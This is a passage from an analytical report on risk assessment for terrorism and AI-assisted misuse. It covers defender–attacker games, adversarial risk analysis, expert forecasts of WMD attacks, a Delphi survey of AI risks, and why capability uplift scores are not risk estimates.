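The National Research Council wanted DHS to calculate terrorists' choices from their aims and options. Such calculations use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### A defender who moves first

Suppose an attacker can attempt one of two attacks. Attack A would kill many people if it succeeded, a loss of 100 to the defender. Attack B would only cause disruption, a loss of 20. The defender can guard against only one of them.

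| Defence | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Expected harm if attacker tries A | Expected harm if attacker tries B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.6 | 30 | 12 |
| Guard A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10 | 12 |
| Guard B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | 4 |

In a **defender–attacker game**, the defender chooses a defence, and the attacker sees it and picks the attack that suits them best. An attacker who wants to do the most harm chooses A if there is no defence, B if the defender guards A, and A if the defender guards B. The expected loss is therefore 12 if the defender guards A and 30 if they guard B, so the defender should guard A, and no expert has to supply an attack probability to reach this result.

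This calculation assumes that the attacker wants exactly what the defender fears. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2008 report, supports that assumption with a captured al-Qaeda training manual, but accepts that other terrorists might have different priorities. It adds that the defender does better than the model predicts if the attacker wants something else. That is true of the total loss, because once A is guarded, no attacker can cause an expected loss above 12, whatever they want. But the model can still overstate the guard's benefit. In the model, guarding A cuts the expected loss from 30 to 12, but if the attacker was only ever interested in B, the loss would have been 12 without the guard.

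### The committee's three alternatives

The committee's first proposal, a decision model, would have kept most of the BTRA's event tree. Wherever the tree assigned probabilities to a terrorist's options, the model would instead select the option with the highest expected damage. It would also drop the stages for how often groups start an attack and whether they attack again, which the committee considered the two most problematic. Ordinary commercial software could then run the model. But without those stages, the model estimates only the harm from an attack already decided on, so an official could use it to compare two vaccines but not to compare bioterrorism with floods.

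Gregory Parnell, whose work the committee cited for this approach, published a fuller version with two co-authors in *Intelligent adversary risk analysis* (2010). Their model includes the defender's decisions before and after an attack and estimates how much each investment would reduce the risk. They demonstrated it with hypothetical data, which shows that the calculation works but not that it ranks real agents correctly.

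The second proposal, in Brown, Carlyle and Wood's *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, was a three-level optimisation in which the defender invests, the attacker responds, and the defender then limits the damage using what the investment provided, such as a stock of vaccine. In their numerical example, the best investment for a budget of 3 leaves three possible attacks, which would do 6, 8 and 7 units of damage before any response. The defender's responders have two options. They can reduce the damage from the second and third attacks by 1 unit each, or from the second attack alone by 2 units.

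If the attacker were certain to choose the second attack, the responders would use the second option and cut the damage to 6. But then the attacker would do better with the third attack, which would still cause 7. In the solution, the attacker chooses each of the two half the time and the responders split their effort equally, so the expected damage is 6.5 either way. If the responders could tell which attack was under way, they could hold the damage to 6 in every case. The calculation now produces the attack probabilities, but they describe how a perfectly calculating attacker should behave towards responders who can't tell the attacks apart, so they aren't a forecast of what real terrorists will do.

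Brown and colleagues also used their model to consider whether the defender should keep its response secret. If the response reduces the damage from every attack by the same percentage, hiding it gains nothing, because knowing about it wouldn't change which attack the attacker chooses. In that case, Brown and colleagues would publicise it in the hope of deterring attackers. If the response works much better against some attacks than others, they suggest hiding it, so that attackers may choose an attack the defender can handle.

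The third proposal was to solve a game many times with random costs. Banks and Anderson, in *Combining Game Theory and Risk Analysis in Counterterrorism*, compared four ways of preparing for a smallpox attack. The government could stockpile vaccine, stockpile it and add a system for spotting outbreaks early, do both and vaccinate key staff, or vaccinate almost everyone in advance. They asked experts for the likely range of each cost. Then, under each of four assumptions about the attacker, they drew random costs from those ranges 100 times and noted which defence came out best each time.

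| Assumption | Stockpile only | Add early warning | Add key staff | Vaccinate everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker does as much harm as possible | 9 wins | 24 | 26 | 41 |
| Baseline: 5% chance of attack if government only stockpiles | 96 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pessimistic: 30% chance | 15 | 29 | 40 | 16 |
| Optimistic: 2% chance | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last three rows, people again have to supply the attack probabilities, although these at least vary with the defence. In the baseline case, the chance of an attack falls from 5% to 1% if the government vaccinates everyone. The table shows officials that the best defence depends mainly on how likely they think an attack is, but Banks and Anderson offered no way to derive those probabilities. Their costs were also rough. They valued a human life at $750,000 in one part of the paper and $2.86 million in another. They reasonably described their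 work as a blueprint for a more rigorous analysis.

### What adversarial risk analysis changes

Game theory usually assumes **common knowledge**, meaning that each side knows the other's aims, beliefs and options, and knows that the other side knows its own. Analysts can then look for a **Nash equilibrium**, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider the common knowledge assumption unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to conceal information. Game theorists can allow for several types of attacker, but they usually assume that both sides agree on how likely each type is.

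**Adversarial risk analysis (ARA)** derives attack probabilities by modeling the attacker's decision. It is used to advise only the defender, so it doesn't need an equilibrium or any shared knowledge. The defender assumes the attacker will choose whatever looks best to the attacker, but doesn't know how the attacker values each outcome or how likely the attacker thinks each attack is to succeed. The defender therefore puts a probability distribution on both.

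When the attacker can see the defence before choosing, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a defence d.
2. Draw one possible attacker at random from the distribution. This gives a value u(a) for the success of each attack a, and the attacker's own estimate q(a, d) of its chance of success.
3. Find the attack with the largest q(a, d) × u(a), which is the one this attacker would choose.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The share of draws in which attack a comes out best is the estimate of P(a | d), the probability of that attack given the defence.
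5. Do the same for every other defence, and calculate the expected loss for each:

Expected loss given d = Σ P(a | d) × P(success | a, d) × harm(a)

The sum covers all possible attacks. Statisticians call the repeated random drawing **Monte Carlo simulation**. This version assumes that a failed attack is worth nothing to the attacker and harms nobody. It also leaves out the cost of the defence, which Rios and Rios Insua include.

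The last line is the familiar product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, except that the threat now depends on the defence.

### Guarding the wrong attack

In the example with attacks A and B, suppose the attacker values a successful B at 1 and a successful A at v. The defender doesn't know v and thinks any value from 0 to 4 is equally likely. Both sides know the chances of success. With no defence, A is worth 0.3v to the attacker and B is worth 0.6, so the attacker chooses A if v is above 2, which has a probability of 50%. The same reasoning for the two defences gives the following results.

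| Defence | Attacker chooses A if | Chance of A | Expected loss | Expected loss if the odds stayed at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | v is above 2 | 50% | 21 | 21 |
| Guard A | v is above 6 | 0% | 12 | 11 |
| Guard B | v is above 2/3 | 83% | 25.7 | 17 |

Guarding B raises the loss from 21 to 25.7, because many attackers switch from the disruptive attack to the deadly one. An analyst who held the attack odds at 50:50 would expect the loss to fall to 17. That analyst would still correctly identify guarding A as the best defence, but fixed odds would mislead a defender who could guard only B, or one who had already guarded A and was thinking of moving the guard.

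Suppose a new AI model raises the chance that an undefended A succeeds from 0.3 to 0.4 and gives no help with B. If the attack odds stayed at 50:50, the expected loss would rise from 21 to 26. But any attacker with v above 1.5 would now choose A, so the probability that A is chosen rises to 62.5% and the expected loss to 29.5. An evaluator who measures only how much the model improves the success rate would miss more than 40% of the increase in expected loss.

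*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and several combined methods to the same illustrative problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material. It concluded that judging the probabilities of an attacker's decisions directly is complex, especially when the attacker adapts to the defence, and that ARA helps by breaking the task into smaller judgements. That seems right for the A and B example. An expert would struggle to say how much guarding B changes the chance of A, but might have a view on whether a group cares more about deaths or disruption. Because the comparison used invented cases, it can't show which method best predicts real attackers.

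### How far each side thinks ahead

The attacker in this example sees the defence before choosing. If the defence is hidden, the defender also has to consider what the attacker expects it to be. Rios and Rios Insua illustrate this with the decision whether to put undercover marshals on all US flights. Would-be hijackers don't know whether there will be marshals, so they have to guess. To model that guess, the government has to consider how hijackers think it makes the decision. That depends on how likely hijackers think the government considers a hijacking. This reasoning can in principle continue forever, and each step is a **level** of strategic reasoning.

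In ARA, the defender continues for as many levels as intelligence can support. At the next level, the defender treats all probabilities as equally likely and checks whether the advice changes under other assumptions. In the marshals example, the defender believes 80% of potential hijackers can analyse the government's decision in this way, and assumes the other 20% think marshals are likely. The simulation gives a 75% overall chance that a potential hijacker attempts a hijacking, with 84% for the first group and 39% for the second. The defender's average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

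The figures are invented, and a 75% chance of an attempted hijacking is very high, but they are still useful for checking how much the extra levels matter. With these scores, marshals are worth having whenever the chance of an attempt is above about 31%. Even if all hijackers were of the second kind, the chance would be 39%, so the advice would be the same. A defender who had done this calculation first could have skipped modelling what hijackers think the government thinks.

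Sometimes the attacker can see the defence but doesn't know what it protects. Suppose an attacker thinks that 20% of sites have a serious weakness, and that the defender posts guards at 90% of the weak sites and 30% of the others. When the attacker sees guards, their estimate of the chance that the site is weak rises from 20% to 43%, because 18% of all sites are weak and guarded and 24% are sound and guarded. ARA can include this kind of inference, but the defender then has to estimate what the attacker believes about how often weak and sound sites are guarded, which adds another level to the analysis.

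### Patrols, passengers and company networks

Airports and ports use a simpler game to schedule patrols. Suppose one patrol can cover either of two terminals and always stops an attack where it is present. A successful attack would cause a loss of 100 at the first terminal and 50 at the second. If the patrol always guards the first, an attacker will go to the second and cause a loss of 50. If it guards the first on a random two-thirds of days and the second on the rest, the expected loss is 33 at either terminal and the attacker can't gain by switching. The defender can publish the two-thirds figure, as long as nobody knows where the patrol will be on a particular day.

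Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California built programs of this kind. Los Angeles International Airport began using one in 2007 to randomise vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Coast Guard began using another in Boston in 2011. The programs suit these jobs well because the defender makes the same decision every day and the possible targets are known. Analysts ranking AI misuse threats, by contrast, must first decide which attacks to include in the game.

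The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS that runs airport screening, wanted a much broader model. According to Route Fifty's *TSA rolls dice on risk model* (2007), it planned to have Boeing build, at no charge, a Monte Carlo model of risks to commercial aviation. The result, the Risk Management Analysis Tool (RMAT), simulated attackers who gathered information and adapted to security measures. It covered more than 60 types of attack, modeled blast damage in detail, and estimated deaths and economic losses.

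RAND reviewed RMAT in 2012 and found that it had helped the TSA understand terrorism risk but was a poor source of exact risk figures, because its results depended on a great many inputs that experts couldn't estimate precisely. Stewart and Mueller (2014) write that the review revealed "a number of key deficiencies". RMAT's problems suggest that adding an adaptive attacker is not enough to repair a risk model. Engineers can test a blast calculation with explosives, but they have no comparable way to test a model of how a terrorist chooses between 60 kinds of attack.

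*Insider threat modeling* (2019) lists applications of ARA to piracy, insurgents' attacks on road networks and urban policing, among other problems. Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019) show in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* how a company with 60 staff and 90 computers could choose security measures and insurance together. They give accidents such as fires ordinary probabilities and model the attacker's decision only for deliberate attacks, which limits the extra work to the threats that need it. They simplified the case and disguised its data for confidentiality, so outsiders can follow the method but can't check how well it served the company.

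### Recent work on AI

Several recent works bring AI into such models. *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses automated driving as its example. *Integrating Adversarial Risk Analysis in Cyber Resilience Assessment* (Rajala, 2026), a master's thesis, applies ARA to small and medium-sized firms, which face more danger partly because AI has made offensive tools easier to obtain. *An adversarial risk analysis framework for software release decision support* (Soyer, Ruggeri and colleagues) uses ARA to decide when a developer should release an AI system. The other decision-makers in this model are the developer's competitors, so a version for misuse would need to add the people who might abuse the system after release.

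Two game models from 2026 are closer to the problem of ranking misuse. In *The Adversarial Discount*, an attacker and a defender each decide how much to invest in AI. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger in general and also weakens the defender's defences. When the defender invests more, the attacker's AI has more to weaken, so the attacker gains more by investing. If that happens in practice, a defence will protect less than its first tests suggest, because those tests used the tools attackers had before they responded to it.

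*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) deals with unknown motives by listing several types of attacker, including one who simply wants to do the most harm. It works out how each type would respond to a defence, assuming that attackers know how the defence works, and judges the defence by the worst response. The method is much like the robust choice that Brown and Cox recommend, and a far-fetched type of attacker can determine the result in the same way.

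To use either approach, analysts first need a list of possible attackers, including people who haven't yet attacked anyone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) is an attempt to provide such a list for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### When the attacker's motives are a guess

A fair criticism of ARA is that it replaces a guess about probabilities with a guess about motives. The A and B example shows how much can depend on that guess. Suppose that half of all attackers care so much about killing that they value A at 10, and the other half have no interest in A. With no defence, the odds are still 50:50 and the expected loss is still 21. But now nobody switches targets when B is guarded, so guarding B cuts the loss to 17, as the analyst with fixed odds predicted, instead of raising it to 25.7.

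Two very different groups of attackers can produce the same record of past attacks, so the defender can't tell from the record whether guarding B will help or do harm. To find out, the defender needs to know whether the people who now attempt B would ever consider A. Intelligence officers, criminologists or the attackers' own statements may give some indication. Red teams, in which people play the part of attackers, can also suggest how such people might respond. The National Academies committee thought red teams were a fairly cheap way to discover what officials had overlooked, but noted that they don't directly show how to divide money between defences.

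Choosing between defences may take less precision than estimating the loss. Guarding A leaves an expected loss of at most 12, whatever the attacker's motives. Guarding B can do better only if the chance that v exceeds 2/3 is below about 31%. For both groups of attackers described above, the chance is well over 31%, so the defender should guard A in either case. An expert who can't draw a full distribution for v may still be able to say whether this chance is above or below 31%.

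Real attackers also make mistakes. ARA can handle some of these easily because it keeps the attacker's beliefs separate from the defender's. Aum Shinrikyo's release of a vaccine strain of anthrax was a poor way to do the most harm, but the group may have misjudged what it had. If attackers wrongly think that an undefended A has only a 0.1 chance of success, everyone in the original example chooses B and the expected loss is 12. The expected loss would rise to 21 if an AI model corrected their mistake, even if the model made neither attack easier to carry out.

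Other attackers may not calculate at all. If some pick A or B at random, guarding B in the original example still raises the expected loss unless they make up more than about 54% of attackers. Paté-Cornell and Guikema's method allows for less consistent choices by making the probability of each attack proportional to its expected value to the attacker. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected value would always take the best option, not just favour it. The disagreement matters little here, because with v fixed at its average of 2, the proportional method gives a loss of 23.5 for guarding B, which is still worse than no defence.

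*Beyond Best Response* (2026) reports tests of this kind on a 16-node computer network, with attackers who sometimes choose at random or accept any attack that is nearly the best. When attackers chose the nearly-best attack that was worst for the defender, a defence planned for fallible attackers scored up to 1.08 points higher, a small difference given that some of the defender's scores were around −97.

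Computation limits how many attacks and stages a model can include. Brown and colleagues could solve large problems if attackers were able to divide their effort between options, but said they had no way to solve even three alternating stages of all-or-nothing decisions. They counted 18 stages in the BTRA's tree, the last of which covers an attack's consequences. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) describes most published examples of ARA as toy models. The most extensive example it reports was for a railway operator worried about pickpockets and fare evaders, who decided only whether to steal. Faster computers will help with the arithmetic, but each extra option also needs an estimate of how attackers value it. Rios Insua's team acknowledge in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* that their method requires more analysis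 than the standard ones.

For AI misuse, that extra work is worth doing only where attackers might switch from one kind of attack to another. ARA suits a fraudster's choice between fake invoices and cloned voices, because both bring in money and investigators can learn from many cases what makes one more attractive. If very few fraudsters would consider a biological attack, analysts can estimate fraud and biological attacks separately and lose little by it. They would still need a figure for how many people might attempt a biological attack, and ARA can't produce that without someone's judgement.

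## How far expert judgement can stand in for data

Too few people have attempted biological attacks for analysts to estimate the number of future attempts from past ones, so they ask experts. The experts' answers are more reliable for some questions than for others.

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. A tester's knowledge of networks helps a great deal in estimating how often a novice gets past a certain kind of login. The tester has seen this step of an attack many times, and a doubter can run a trial to check the estimate. That knowledge helps less in forecasting whether criminals will black out a city within five years, because the tester has never seen such an attack and will find out only once, years later, whether the forecast was right. It helps hardly at all in deciding whether a government should worry more about blackouts than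 about epidemics, which depends on forecasts and also on how the government weighs deaths against money. The BTRA's event tree mixed estimates of technical steps with forecasts of terrorists' choices.

### Calibration

Forecasters are **calibrated** if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. Of all the events they rate at 20%, about one in five should happen. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on one day in five, someone who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

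The **Brier score** also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Over ten days, two of them wet, a forecaster who always says 20% scores 0.16. One who says 90% on the wet days and 5% on the dry days scores 0.004.

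Scoring works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose one expert gives an attack a 1% chance this year, another gives it 0.1%, and nothing happens. They score 0.0001 and 0.000001, so both look excellent, but their estimates of expected loss differ tenfold, which could move the threat from the top of a ranking to the bottom. It would take centuries of records to tell which expert was right. Analysts can instead test experts on questions whose answers will soon be known, and hope that the skill carries over.

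### What 85 specialists expected in 2005

Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security specialists in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports their estimates for four kinds of attack. The nuclear question covered any attack with a nuclear explosion. The other three covered terrorist attacks with biological weapons that caused numerous deaths, terrorist attacks with chemical weapons that did the same, and terrorist use of a "dirty bomb" that spread radioactive material over a major part of a city.

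| Attack | Within five years: average (median) | Within ten years: average (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) |
| Biological | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) |
| Chemical | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) |
| Radiological | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) |

The ten-year median for chemical attack is probably a misprint, because fewer than half of the answers to that question were below 20%.

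*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks had happened by 2024. That claim depends partly on the wording. Insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine in 2007, but the blasts seem to have killed far more people than the gas. Sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013, but Western governments blamed the Syrian army, not terrorists.

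The absence of attacks is only weak evidence that the specialists were wrong. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid, but a 27% chance of a dirty bomb leaves a 73% chance of no dirty bomb. For a nuclear attack within ten years, the survey average implied a 71% chance of no attack, while a sceptic who put the risk at 2% would have implied 98%. Anyone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the sceptic, but only by 58% to 42%.

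Ten years without a nuclear attack count far more heavily against the four respondents who were certain there would be one. The absence of all four kinds of attack is also stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the risks were independent, the averages implied only a 20% chance of ten years without any of the four. Lugar warned that they were not independent, and if the same circumstances drove all four, the chance could have been as high as 60%. The averages were therefore probably too high, but it is unclear by how much.

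Booker and colleagues are harsher and call the specialists' predictive ability poor. They base part of this criticism on applying the five-year estimates to three successive five-year periods, although Lugar had asked about only one. Their findings about the order of the threats are more damaging. They reconstructed 651 individual answers from the survey's charts and found that the kind of weapon and the time horizon together explained only 8% of the variation. Differences between respondents presumably explained much of the rest. Lugar had described a biological attack as slightly more likely than a nuclear one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the radiological estimates were clearly higher than the nuclear ones. An unusual number of answers fell between 50% and 59%, probably because some people wrote 50% when they didn't know.

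The choice of respondents may also have raised the estimates. Lugar had co-written the law that paid for securing Soviet weapons, and he picked people whose opinions he valued. Almost four-fifths of them thought their country spent too little on preventing the spread of such weapons, and none thought it spent too much. They may have been right, but people who think a danger is small seldom specialise in it. Lugar said that his survey was not a scientific poll, yet of the 119 later documents that Booker and colleagues found citing it, only 14 rejected its methods or results.

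### A forecast for the end of 2013

Congress also set up the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Proliferation and Terrorism. The term WMD covers all four kinds of weapon in Lugar's survey, but the commission concentrated on nuclear and biological weapons. Its report, *World at Risk* (2008), opens with a forecast that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a WMD somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively and urgently. The commission thought a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one.

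The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism interviewed more than 250 officials and experts, but the Cato Institute's *predicting alarmism* complained that the Commission never explained how it got from the interviews to a probability of an attack above 50%. Its progress report (2010) gave four reasons, all of which would be just as true if the probability were 5%: terrorists were trying to obtain these weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, their organisations had global reach, and the necessary materials and technology were spreading.

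*Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* (Mauroni, 2014) reports that by the end of 2013 there had been hoaxes and a few failed attempts to use the poison ricin, but no terrorist WMD attack anywhere. Mauroni did not use the FBI's broader legal definition of WMD, which includes ordinary explosives. It was never clear how large an attack would have fulfilled the forecast. Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, said the estimate behind it allowed for a single letter bomb that killed one or several people (Arms Control Association, *WMD Commission Issues Findings*). An attack that small belongs at the opposite end of a ranking from an epidemic that kills a million people.

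The "unless" clause makes the forecast even harder to score. The commission could have said that it was right if there was an attack, and that the world had listened if there wasn't. But its own progress report makes the second claim harder to defend. Fourteen months after the forecast, the commission reported that the risk had continued to grow, and gave the government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. Mauroni also doubted that government policy deserved the credit. The campaign against al-Qaeda may have disrupted terrorists' plans, or terrorists may never have been very interested in such weapons or able to use them. Five years without an attack doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

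If "more likely than not" meant 51%, the outcome had a 49% chance even if the commission was right. A sceptic who said 5% would have given the outcome a 95% chance, about twice as high. That is weak evidence for the sceptic, and it overlaps with the evidence from Lugar's survey because the two forecasts covered some of the same years. Graham Allison also contributed to both, answering Lugar's questionnaire and later sitting on the commission.

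The commission also said plans must assume that whatever is likely to happen will happen. This is a poor rule for setting priorities, because planners who follow it would treat a 51% chance as a certainty and have no guidance on a 5% chance of something far worse.

### From forecasting politics to forecasting AI

Forecasters of ordinary political events have a much longer record. In the 1980s and 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from political experts, who on average did worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Results were more encouraging in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence agency funded from 2011. Some participants, now known as **superforecasters**, were consistently much better than the rest, mostly on questions that were resolved within about a year.

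That skill did not carry over well to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who assumed the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Todd's own forecasts, made in March 2025 by extending existing trends to the end of 2026, were also too slow.

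These errors are correlated, because if AI advances faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low. The comparison still shows that a good record of forecasting elections and wars is not enough to qualify someone to estimate what AI will soon let attackers do. It can't show that company leaders are well calibrated, since people who always predict rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid.

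The forecasts of WMD terrorism were probably too high, and the forecasts of AI progress were too low. Estimating the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack requires judging both terrorists' behaviour and AI's abilities. The errors in these two judgements might partly cancel out, but analysts have no sound basis for correcting the estimate in either direction.

### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

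A **Delphi study** elicits expert judgement in rounds, letting participants see others' answers and revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, and written reasons help show when people have understood a question differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round study of 272 AI experts, conducted in late 2025.

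The experts rated 24 risks on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Substantial" harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties, and "severe" harm meant up to a million deaths. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts judged how likely each level of harm was over the next five years, both if organisations and governments carried on as usual and if they adopted practical safeguards. These are the business-as-usual results for four of the five risks with the highest average severity.

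| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and all 24 more than a 5% chance even with practical safeguards. If the risks were independent, 24 chances of 5% would make at least one catastrophe 71% likely by late 2030. The risks overlap a good deal, so the experts' answers don't imply a figure that high. The financial threshold of $100 billion is also lower than it sounds, at about a thousandth of the world's annual output. Unemployment, for example, could reach it without causing what most people would call a catastrophe.

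The format may also have pushed the numbers up. People who have to divide probability among fixed categories tend to put some in each. An expert who had no idea and spread it evenly over the five severity levels would give catastrophe 20%, very close to the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The panel wasn't simply doing that, because an even spread gives an average severity of 3.0. But a tendency towards even spreading could help explain why no risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

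The study can't be used to rank biological misuse against cyberattack, because it has both in one category, along with autonomous, nuclear and chemical weapons. Two experts might both estimate 21%, one thinking mainly of malware and the other of epidemics. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under "dangerous capabilities" too. "False information", the fifth of the most severe risks, covers AI that misleads people inadvertently, so it is of little use for judging deliberate influence campaigns.

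The intervals make even the order of the broad categories doubtful. They describe how far the panel's average might move with a different group of similar experts. Asking 2,000 people would narrow the intervals, but nobody would know more about the future. Overlapping intervals don't always mean the experts disagree about the order. Suppose one expert gives biological catastrophe 2% and cyber catastrophe 4%, while another says 20% and 40%. Their estimates differ tenfold, but both consider the cyber catastrophe twice as likely. A future study could ask the same people about each type of misuse separately and report how many ranked each one first. That would remove much of the effect of some experts being more pessimistic than others, which probably accounted for much of the variation in Lugar's survey.

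### Many small questions or one large one

SaferAI, a non-profit that builds numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, asks experts narrow questions. A typical question is how likely a certain kind of attacker is to complete one step of an attack on a certain target, with help from an AI model that can solve test problems up to a stated difficulty. The modellers then combine the answers with estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much damage a successful attack does. The alternative is to describe the AI model to the experts in detail and ask them directly how much damage it will cause in a year.

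SaferAI's experts said that narrow questions were easier to think about. Such questions also make it more likely that everyone has the same attack in mind, whereas two people estimating total damage may be imagining different events. Some research from the 1980s and 1990s supports breaking questions down, although it is unclear how well it applies to models of this kind. Breaking questions down also shows where the risk comes from, which is its most practical advantage. If most of the risk depends on one step, defenders know what to work on, and a critic can challenge the number for that step without rejecting the overall estimate.

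The argument for asking experts directly for the total risk is that the individual steps may be easier to estimate than how people will respond to the attacks. Attackers will try more often if attacks become profitable. Defenders will spend more as their losses grow, and may use AI to find their own weaknesses first. The easiest targets will run out, and governments may intervene. An expert who gives a single figure can allow for all this, while a model that multiplies fixed quantities leaves it out. Agreement on the individual steps may then be misleading, because the experts might reject how the model combines their answers. Test scores also give only a limited description of an AI model, and some of SaferAI's experts thought the test problems had little to do with the step they were estimating.

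SaferAI accepts that its models are too static, but doubts that asking experts direct questions would solve the problem. The experts would still have to work out how attackers and defenders will react, but without writing down their reasoning. SaferAI could add links between the quantities in its models, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might do more harm than leaving the links out.

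The accuracy of an estimate made by multiplying smaller ones depends on whether their errors are related. Suppose an attack has five steps and the experts are wrong about each by a factor of 1.5. If some estimates are too high and others too low at random, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.5. If all five are too low because the AI model is better than the experts realise, the product will be wrong by a factor of 7.6. A direct estimate that was wrong by a factor of five would be less accurate than the product in the first case but more accurate in the second. Todd's comparison gives some reason to fear the second case, since most forecasters underestimated AI at the same time.

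SaferAI would like to use both methods and compare them, but hasn't yet had the time or the money to pay enough cybersecurity experts. Until someone makes that comparison, the choice of method depends mostly on what the estimate is for. Someone choosing between safeguards needs to know which steps matter, and a direct estimate doesn't show that. Someone ranking cyberattack against fraud needs the totals, and should ask for them by both methods. If multiplying the estimates for each step gives $2 billion a year and the same experts directly estimate $10 billion, averaging the two would hide the gap between them, which is the most useful result. The experts may be allowing for something the model omits, such as a surge in attempts, and the analyst should ask them what it is.

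## Estimating what AI adds to biological misuse

Estimating what AI adds to the risk of biological misuse requires knowing both how much a model helps people with biology and how many people would use that help to start an epidemic. Researchers can now measure the help, which gives experts evidence that Lugar's survey respondents did not have, but they cannot run a trial to find out how many people would misuse it.

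### Why a test score isn't a risk estimate

Uplift is what AI adds to a baseline, and its size depends on what the analyst measures and which baseline they choose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the label "uplift study" because the label specifies neither the study's design nor the quantity of interest. One analyst may use "uplift" to mean an increase in a person's chance of finishing a laboratory task, while another may mean an increase in deaths worldwide.

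Baselines differ just as much. SaferAI's baseline is attackers who make little or no use of AI (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). Trials, including companies' own, usually compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. A new model can show a large uplift over the internet but almost none over the AI people already have.

Murray and colleagues point out that even a well-measured capability is only the source of a risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trial finds a model raises people's chance of completing the steps it helps with from 2% to 10%. They complete the remaining steps 10% of the time with or without AI, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people.

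| Situation | Attempts a year | Steps AI helps with | Other steps | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 2% | 10% | 200 |
| AI helps everyone who tries | 1 | 10% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Safeguards deny help to half of them | 1 | 6% | 10% | 600 |
| Safeguards as above, but AI doubles the attempts | 2 | 6% | 10% | 1,200 |
| AI helps everyone, but attempts are rare | 0.01 | 10% | 10% | 10 |

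The trial would measure the same fivefold uplift in every case with AI. But AI adds 800 deaths a year in the second row, 400 in the third, 1,000 in the fourth and 8 in the last, where the baseline is 2. A model's score on a biology quiz is even further from a risk estimate, because it doesn't measure whether people succeed more often with the model's help.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

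Two mid-2025 trials of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, show how wide that last gap can be.

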